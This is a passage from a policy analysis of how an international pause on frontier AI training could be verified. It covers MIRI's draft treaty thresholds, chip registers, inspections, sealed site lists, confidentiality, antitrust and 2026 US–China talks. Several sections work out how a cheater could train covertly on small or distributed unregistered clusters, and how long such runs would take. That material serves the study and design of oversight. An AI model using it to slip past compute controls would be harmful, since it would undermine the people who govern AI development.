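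A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download many of them. Governments couldn't take back the downloaded copies, but they could try to limit how much people improve them.

The 16-chip limit should make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips too slow to be useful. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

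10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or almost five years

MIRI's own estimate is only two years, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed. Those are the safer assumptions, since a cheater would use the fastest method available. The treaty also counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer could not lower its reported total by using shorter numbers.

| Limit | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% of peak |
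|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: approval needed | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of an older model | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on training a new model | 5 years | 2 years |

The 16-chip limit gives much weaker protection against the misuse of older models. A group could download one, train it further on 16 H100s and pass the 10²³ FLOP limit within six months without having to register the chips. Under MIRI's assumptions, doing this unregistered would take two years only if the treaty required registration of any cluster with more than one or two chips.

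Some people object that the 16-chip limit on unregistered clusters is far too low, which is a good argument if the treaty aims only to prevent frontier runs of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 2,500 years for a run of that size. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 60 years to match it. A limit of 64 would also exempt more universities and small companies from registration. But 64 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 months, or in six months on MIRI's assumptions. A treaty with a higher training limit could safely allow larger unregistered clusters.

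Under the original definition, a cheater could also spread a training run over many groups of chips, each too small to require registration, and link them over the internet. The treaty already banned this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extends the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

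The new limit allows fewer chips with large memories in an unregistered group. MIRI calculates that it would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would visit each site and might report it. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments.

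### How other proposals differ

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Each high-performance chip would get an identifier at the factory, and a central register would record its owner, location, transfers and declared use. Each chip would also carry a licence for a fixed amount of computation. Once it had used that amount, it would stop or slow down until an authority renewed the licence. The authority would start a pause by refusing renewals. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a software update could add such licences to existing chips within a year, but they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low.

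The March 2025 version of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model and a separate limit on how fast the model can run. The computation total would include the compute used to produce the training data. If an earlier model wrote that data, the total would also include the compute that trained the earlier model, and so on back to material that a person has significantly changed. Auditors would have to judge how much editing is significant.

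*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. A companion agreement would let only states that met the agency's standards import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Belfield does not aim to stop training, and the agency would promote frontier AI as well as inspect it.

| Proposal | Compute limit | What countries or companies would report |
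|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²²; ban above 10²³ for further training of older models | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, every planned transfer of AI chips, every planned run above 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A level for experts to set and revise; they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example from other proposals | Chip production and sales; each chip's owner, location and use; large cloud customers |
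| *Keep the Future Human* | Hard caps on training compute and on the speed of running a model | All compute behind a model, including earlier models that wrote its data |
| Belfield | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Planned frontier runs, large data centres, transfers of advanced chips |

*How to Catch a GPU* compares training bans with limits ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in MIRI's treaty, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The limits differ partly because some would have to last longer than others. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then in just over six years 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today. If they become ten times as efficient every year, this will take three years. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so its treaty sets a low limit and also restricts research into better algorithms.

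The proposals also leave different safety margins. The draft treaty sets its training ban to start slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. Someone confident that today's models are safe, who wants only to prevent much larger ones, would choose a higher threshold.

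Belfield's 10²⁶ threshold would trigger a risk assessment and tests rather than a ban. Belfield expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body could propose lowering the ban's threshold as algorithms improved.

How strict a compute cap is also depends on what counts toward it. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on text written by another model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Aguirre's method counts the training compute of both models, so the total is at least 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's treaty counts the compute used in a training run and has no explicit rule for earlier models, so the total would probably be 10²⁵ FLOP. For this model, a cap under Aguirre's method could be 21 times as high as one under MIRI's treaty and still be equally strict.

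### Which states would have to join?

The training limit largely determines how many countries an agreement would have to cover. To break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a country outside the agreement would need about 79,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. For a limit of 10²⁶ it would need about 7,900, and for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ only about 80. A pause at 10²⁷ could therefore concentrate on the few countries with very large data centres, while one at MIRI's limit would need almost every country to join, or some way to keep the others from training.

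Which countries need to take part also depends on the length of the pause. The draft treaty estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–China pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up. These rough guesses from 2025 suggest that the two countries could manage a six-month pause by themselves but would need others for a long one.

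An agreement between only the United States and China would still leave gaps in the reports. In the earlier example, the American company Ridgeway owns 20,000 H100s in a Gulf state and rents most of them to the French developer Corvane. Washington could order Ridgeway to declare the chips and the lease, so the count would be right. But Chinese inspectors could not enter the building without the Gulf state's permission, and neither government could make Corvane explain its jobs in France. Many companies would then have a reason to rent abroad to escape checks on their work.

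The two governments would also lack some of the production records they need to check each other's totals, because the main factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's membership would be diplomatically difficult. The draft treaty suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections without formally joining, much as it already does for its nuclear sites. The smallest workable membership is probably the United States, China, the places that make the chips and their key components, and the countries that host large clusters.

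Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. The obstacles to including China are hostility between it and the US, Chinese anger at US export controls and Western fears of espionage. Belfield's chip register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up and would help to trace smuggled chips. But none of the six would report the chips Huawei makes in China, so the register could not show that China had paused. A smaller group that includes China would be more useful for a pause than a larger one without it.

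MIRI expects most other countries to follow the United States and China into the agreement. Members could buy chips and use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for inspections. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and chip-making equipment, and members might ban imports of their AI services. They could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, but the coalition could end this access too.

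These incentives would probably work on countries that depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, as most countries with many AI chips do. They would work less well on a government willing to accept isolation. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. A ban on chip sales also takes years to have its full effect. The chips a country already has will wear out and become outdated, but about 80 working H100s would be enough to exceed the treaty's limit.

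Members would have to monitor the countries that stayed out, which would take the most work at the start, when there were many outsiders and few members to share it. A member could also hide forbidden research in a country outside the agreement, so the treaty would ban members and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting such research anywhere.

### Who would receive the reports?

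Governments could exchange registers directly, send them to an international agency, or keep the details at home and send a central body only totals.

| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Who may challenge them | What follows a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | Each government holds the other's | The other government | Whatever the other government decides, including resuming its own training |
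| International agency | The agency; under MIRI's draft, also the United States and China | Any member, but under the draft a council decides on inspections | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions; in Belfield's plan, loss of chip imports |
| Body that sees only summaries | National regulators | The body can question totals and a regulator's methods | Loss of certification |

A bilateral exchange is the simplest to set up and involves no third party that could leak the data. MIRI includes one as an early step in a possible path to the full treaty. Each year, the two governments would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, the hardware behind them, and the locations and capacities of their data centres. They would also give notice of very large training runs. Annual reports would be too slow to check a pause, but they would give both sides practice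 at compiling and comparing lists. However, no neutral party could settle a dispute, and other countries would have to trust what the two governments reported.

Under the full treaty, the technical body would receive every declaration and inspection result and pass them in full to the United States and China, which would also continue their own intelligence work. The arrangement is therefore closer to a bilateral exchange with a shared staff than to an independent agency. That makes it more acceptable to two governments that would not rely on anyone else's judgement, but smaller countries would be handing data about their chips to both superpowers.

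Belfield contrasts an agency that inspects companies and data centres with a proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that certifies whole jurisdictions. Such a body would check whether a country's regulator was doing its job, so it could work mainly from summaries and leave the serial numbers and job logs with the regulator. It could still notice some errors, for example if the United States reported 20,000 American-owned chips in the Gulf state and the Gulf state reported 15,000. But it could not detect a government that falsified its own totals consistently. This might be enough among allies, whose main worry is careless companies, but not between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's government.

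### Who could demand an inspection?

Under the draft treaty, any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could approve an inspection only by consensus. The draft does not require a member to recuse itself when it is the one under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A better rule would let the inspection go ahead unless the Council agreed to stop it.

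The treaty also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That may be enough to follow up specific tips, but it is far too few for a random search. In the earlier example of 20 hidden sites among 10,000 candidates, 20 random visits would have only a 4% chance of finding at least one.

Its deadlines would also be too long to enforce the lowest training limits. A member that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the complaining country waited for the explanation before asking for an inspection, at least six days would pass before inspectors got in. An undeclared hall of 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 5.8 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same hall about 19 months, which leaves plenty of time for the complaint process.

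### What would happen after a false report?

If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council would need consensus to find a violation, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. In practice, the main deterrent for each would be what the other might do alone, as in a bilateral exchange.

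A country could take protective actions without the Council's prior approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. It would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above its training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a company that miscounted its compute and passed the limit by 10%, just as it would to a secret state project.

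The treaty has some protection against such mistakes. The accused government gets a chance to explain, any military or other protective action must be proportionate, and a government that discovers an illegal run must report and stop it. But the draft does not promise lighter treatment for governments that report their own errors. Adding that promise, along with a published margin for counting errors, would give governments a reason to correct a bad declaration before others find it.

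Companies would face penalties under national law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest fines, loss of export rights and bans from markets. As an example, they cite TD Bank, which the US Treasury fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. A fine of that size would be about 13% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading developer might accept the risk. Losing its supply of new chips would hurt it far more. Belfield also proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give buyers and sellers a reason to keep the register accurate.

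A country that expected to be caught might leave the treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or destroy them under supervision. If it refused, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run at a site with 20,000 H100s in 145 days, well before the notice period ended. The draft's commentary mentions stronger options, such as letting the United States and China each install switches that could permanently disable the other's clusters.

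## Why might states and companies refuse to disclose, and what could meet their objections?

A register that helps inspectors know where to look would also help anyone else who obtained it. Governments would worry about enemies and spies, and companies about competitors and courts. China would also have to account for chips that the United States did not intend it to have. Arms control has dealt with many of these worries, with mixed results.

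### Would a list of sites help an attacker?

Frontier data centres would be attractive targets in a war, and a country that had fallen behind in AI might try to sabotage them in peacetime. MIRI's draft treaty allows military strikes as a last resort, so a government that registered its data centres under the treaty would be giving their locations to states that might later bomb them.

A list of sites would give an attacker little new information about the largest ones. Epoch AI's public catalogue already covers nearly half of the world's AI compute, and intelligence agencies probably know of more. The list would be more useful to an attacker for finding small or disguised sites. Floor plans and the positions of substations would also help an attacker, but the list could omit them because inspectors don't need them until they arrive.

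India and Pakistan already exchange this sort of information. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have swapped lists of them every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. Neither side inspects the other, so the lists may be incomplete. A pause agreement could prohibit attacks only on declared data centres, which would give governments a reason to declare them.

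A government that still refused could hand over a sealed list and open it one site at a time. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a scheme like this for arms control in 2019, with North Korea as their example. It uses the hashes described earlier:

seal = hash of (site entry + random number)

The government writes an entry for each site, adds a different random number to each, and gives the other side only the resulting hashes. When inspectors choose an entry, the government reveals its contents and random number. The inspectors recalculate the hash, which will match only if nobody has changed the entry. Without the random number, an attacker who suspected 500 places, each with up to 100,000 chips, could guess the entries by trying all 50 million combinations on an ordinary computer. A 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try.

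Suppose a country seals 100 entries, five of them false, and each month inspectors open ten at random and visit the sites. They have a 42% chance of finding a false entry in the first month and an 84% chance within three months. By then the country has revealed only 30 addresses, and it could refuse to reveal more if relations broke down.

Sealing can't reveal a site that the government left off the list. But if a satellite later finds the site, the government can't claim it was listed from the start, because it would have no matching seal. Sealing answers the objection about attacks well, but it is less useful when inspectors need the whole list at once, for example to compare it with chip production. The government could, however, disclose the total number of chips separately.

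### Military and intelligence computing

Governments run some of their AI on classified networks and would not want foreigners near those machines. For a similar reason, nuclear inspection rules allow a state without nuclear weapons to withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. A similar exemption for chips would be riskier, because an intelligence agency's chips can train the same model as a cloud company's.

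The parties could allow each state a fixed number of uninspected chips, small enough that they could not complete a forbidden run during the pause:

largest exemption = compute limit ÷ (FLOP/s achieved by each chip × length of the pause in seconds)

| Limit on a training run | Six-month pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 H100s | 4,000 H100s |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 H100s | 40 H100s |

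These figures assume chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, so cautious negotiators would choose lower ones. An exemption looks workable for a short pause with a high limit, but under MIRI's limit it would be too small for any serious military use. Inspectors could enforce the quota with a meter on the power line outside each site, which would reveal almost nothing about the work inside. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 16,000 H100-equivalents draw about 13 megawatts. If all the exempt sites together used less power than that, they probably could not hold many more chips than that.

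Iraq showed the danger of leaving places uninspected. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted these inspections. After the Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared material but had not searched the other buildings.

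The agency's board responded in 1992 by reaffirming its right to inspect undeclared places. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that requires a description of every building on a nuclear site and often lets inspectors in at 24 hours' notice. The host may restrict what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets, provided it helps them answer their questions another way. The equivalent for a data centre would be access to every hall on a declared site, with screens switched off and labels covered. The reform took six years, so a pause agreement should include these powers from the start.

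Inspectors can also be spies. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Joint teams using equipment that the host can examine and keep afterwards would reduce the opportunities for espionage, but no government could rule it out. Military secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit what inspectors see, but a poor reason for an exemption with no size limit.

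### Research methods and model weights

Companies would guard their workload records more closely than their inventories. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets and hinder innovation. They propose examining and restricting any device that inspectors attach to a cluster, and leaving small-scale computing unmonitored.

The chemical industry faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, governments declare factories that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. They can mark the information as confidential, and the treaty's inspectorate then restricts who may read it. During a challenge inspection, the host may shroud equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present,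 so the inspectors don't learn the rest of a company's recipe.

A similar test for AI would confirm that a job was inference of a declared model without identifying the customer or copying the model. For most information, much simpler restrictions would be enough:

| Information | Who sees it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute and its division among uses | The public | Rounded figures, published after a delay |
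| Addresses, chip counts, owners and tenants | The inspectorate | Restricted files, or seals until a visit |
| Job records | Auditors or inspectors | Reading on the company's premises, with no copies |
| Code, training data and model weights | Normally nobody outside the company | A trusted computer that reports only whether the work followed the rules |

The first three rows need no new technology, but the fourth depends on a trusted computer that engineers have not yet built. Until they do, developers have good reason to refuse to load their weights into a machine that a rival helped design. The parties could avoid the problem by switching off more of the chips.

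A restricted body also has to protect the secrets it receives. In 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom they accused of trying to hack the chemical weapons inspectorate's wireless network. An inspectorate that held every frontier developer's job records would be a much more valuable target, which is the best argument for leaving those records with their owners.

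The chemical precedent is weaker for disputed sites. As of 2025, no country had requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody knew how well the arrangements for one would work between hostile governments. The US Senate also barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories, and a 1998 law lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If China claimed the same right for its data centres, its declarations would be hard to check.

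### Costs and plans

Even without job records, compute figures can reveal a company's finances. Suppose a company with $2 billion in quarterly revenue reports that 300,000 H100s served customers throughout the quarter. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost about $1.3 billion. Competitors could work out that the company spent about 65% of its revenue on computing and guess how far it could cut prices. They could also use advance notice of a large training run to estimate when its next model would be released.

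Publishing only a range would hide much of this. With a range of 200,000 to 400,000 chips, for example, the estimated cost would be anywhere from 43% to 86% of revenue. The auditor would still have the exact number and could confirm that the company had obeyed the rule. Companies could notify only the inspectorate of a planned training run, and its staff would not be allowed to own or trade shares in those companies.

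The objection therefore applies much more strongly to publication than to confidential reporting. Companies already show some of these figures to investors, auditors and cloud providers under confidentiality agreements. Small developers that rent from one provider may be more exposed because that provider might also be a competitor, but the provider already knows how many chips they rent.

### Could competitors legally agree to pause?

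Developers that agreed among themselves to stop training could break competition law, because they would be agreeing not to improve their products. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would have a better motive, but that may not be enough. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense that price competition among its members would endanger public safety.

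Sharing compute data carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause, but it could still help competitors coordinate their prices or output. Until 2023, US guidance for health care generally accepted exchanges of price or cost data if an outside party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of the total. Frontier AI developers would struggle to meet those conditions because there are few leading developers, one or two may hold more than a quarter of the compute, and three-month-old data would be nearly useless for checking a six-month pause.

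The usual remedy for antitrust risk is to involve a government. If a law requires each company to report separately to a regulator, the companies haven't agreed on anything with one another. They may also lobby together for a mandatory pause, because US law protects attempts to influence legislation. For a voluntary pause, the President could use a provision of the Defense Production Act that gives approved industry agreements a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it for a training pause, the government would have to argue that the pause served national defence, and the protection would not extend to European law.

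Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement between companies, but it doesn't have to stop a pause that governments order. It also shouldn't stop a company from giving its own records to an independent auditor, as long as the auditor doesn't pass one company's plans to another.

### Chips that China was not supposed to have

A full Chinese declaration would include chips smuggled in despite US export controls, which the Chinese government has avoided discussing. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the news agency AFP asked about a US lawmaker's statement that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China. Mao replied that she was "not familiar with the specifics" and that China's position on the controls was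 consistent.

A pause can't leave these chips out because, if Epoch AI's median estimate is right, they could together complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days. But their owners would be afraid that disclosure would expose their suppliers.

South Africa's nuclear declaration suggests a way around this. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an opening inventory of its nuclear material that October. Inspectors tested whether the inventory was complete by comparing it with years of operating records from the country's enrichment plants. In March 1993, President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The government had declared the uranium from the weapons without disclosing what it had been for. Inspectors examined the weapons programme itself only after the announcement.

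China could likewise declare smuggled chips without explaining how it got them. Inspectors could attach their own numbered tags to the chips and keep the manufacturer's serial numbers sealed, so the US would not learn who had sold them. That is probably the information Chinese owners most want to protect. The US would still learn roughly how many chips had evaded its export controls. If manufacturers' records showed lawful deliveries of 1 million chips and China declared 1.6 million of the same models, about 600,000 must have arrived some other way.

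China would also worry that the United States could use the register to tighten export controls. Monthly figures for Huawei's output might show whether limits on foreign memory were slowing production. The parties could promise not to use treaty data for trade restrictions, but China couldn't prove that a new restriction had come from its declaration instead of from intelligence. MIRI's plan to pass all the data to both governments makes this problem worse. An inspectorate that kept company-level production figures to itself would suit China better, but American officials would then have to trust its calculations.

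China would have more reason to accept the risk of disclosure if it got something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could replace bans on sales to whole countries. American firms could then sell more chips to Chinese firms, and inspectors could monitor their use. But some supporters of a slowdown want to keep export controls. Amodei, for example, has called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington, in his September essay, to act against smuggling and Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad.

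Technical safeguards can't settle this objection, because it is partly a dispute over the agreement's purpose. If the United States insists on full disclosure and on keeping its export controls unchanged, China would be giving its rival more information about the industry those controls are meant to hold back.

### Incumbents and surveillance

Reporting rules can protect large companies from competition, since a firm with thousands of employees can handle paperwork that would burden a start-up. How serious this problem is depends on the threshold. An operator with 10,000 H100s has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and can afford to hire someone to do the reporting. MIRI's 16-chip limit would also cover universities and small firms. Free reporting software and help from cloud providers would reduce the burden, but the lower the limit on training, the harder it is to spare small operators.

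A pause also affects competitors unequally, even if the paperwork costs nothing. Under a fixed limit on training, companies behind the frontier could keep improving their models until they reached the limit. If training required approval, officials might approve mainly established companies with large compliance departments. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help smaller rivals challenge such decisions.

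The surveillance objection is more serious. A government with access to detailed job logs could learn which newspapers, opposition groups or foreign companies were using AI, and for what. Some verification tools could also be misused. For example, a remote switch that enforces a pause could turn off a political opponent's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of such a tool. They also worry that governments could abuse improved lie detectors meant for interviewing staff.

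Verifying a pause on large training runs doesn't require information about individual conversations. Cloud companies could report chip-hours for each large customer and a combined total for the rest. Auditors investigating a job could inspect a random sample on the provider's premises. With a high reporting threshold, these limits would meet most of governments' objection to disclosing this information to each other. They offer much less protection to people whose own government already demands the underlying logs, and an international agreement could give that government a respectable excuse to collect more.

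### New START and the limits of the nuclear comparison

New START, the last major nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia, shows how much rivals can disclose and how easily they can stop disclosing it. The treaty took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical features of their missiles, launchers and bombers. They also sent each other more than 25,000 notices of movements and other changes, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Hosts covered the warheads during inspections so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

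Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and notices in response, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The political relationship had broken down, though the verification methods had worked for years and counting missiles was no harder in 2023 than before.

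A pause would leave less time to react to such a breakdown, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run within months, while large nuclear forces take years to build. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The parties to a pause could set a short deadline, say two weeks after a missed report, after which the other side could resume training.

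Chips also differ from nuclear material in ways that affect what governments would have to disclose:

| | Warheads and uranium | AI chips | Consequence for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments own the warheads | Private companies own most chips and rent many of them out | Customers' secrets are at stake too |
| Legitimate use | Little civilian use for weapons-grade material | Millions serve ordinary businesses | Possession proves nothing, so inspectors must ask about use |
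| Physical traces | Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later | Wiping the memory can remove the evidence of a job | Operators must save records while the work runs |
| Amount that matters | The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its yardstick | Better algorithms reduce the compute needed every year | The limits need regular revision |
| Reversing a violation | Inspectors can remove the material | A copy of the model may survive anywhere | Inspectors need to catch a run before it ends |

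Most of these differences make disclosure more intrusive or more urgent. But chips are fairly easy to trace, and counting them doesn't reveal how to make them. The nuclear precedents are therefore most relevant to chip inventories, while the chemical industry's experience is a better guide to disclosing workloads.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about counting chips. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. They include an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no commitment to limit training, declare compute or admit inspectors. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a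 new AI safety*, reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to use the dialogue to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. A week after Bessent's remarks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

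Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. This report is weaker evidence than an official text. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

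An incident channel could still be useful practice for a pause. Each government would need a staffed office, a secure line and rules on what to report, as it would for a compute register. But the channel would carry only what the sender chose to disclose, and neither side would have to check it.

Support for a pause has grown slightly among company leaders. Amodei called one infeasible and undesirable in November. In December he backed a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", but put the chances of getting one at "very low", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He also warned against the United States delaying on its own, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). Verification is central to his proposal, but Amodei doesn't speak for the US government. Trump has rejected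 calls for a pause because he says it would help China, and in September he said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Beijing neither accepted nor rejected a pause when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 December whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown of the kind Amodei had described. According to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, Mao replied that China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums, leading to a framework with broad consensus. She also called for better measures to prevent a loss of control. Negotiating through the UN could make an agreement more legitimate to smaller countries, but it would also take longer, since many more governments would have to agree on what to disclose.

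In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a reporter asked about a Washington Post report that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead over China. Mao accused US intelligence agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets and said that China would defend its "right to development". A government that holds this view is unlikely to let American inspectors read its companies' job logs, but it might let a joint team count its chips.
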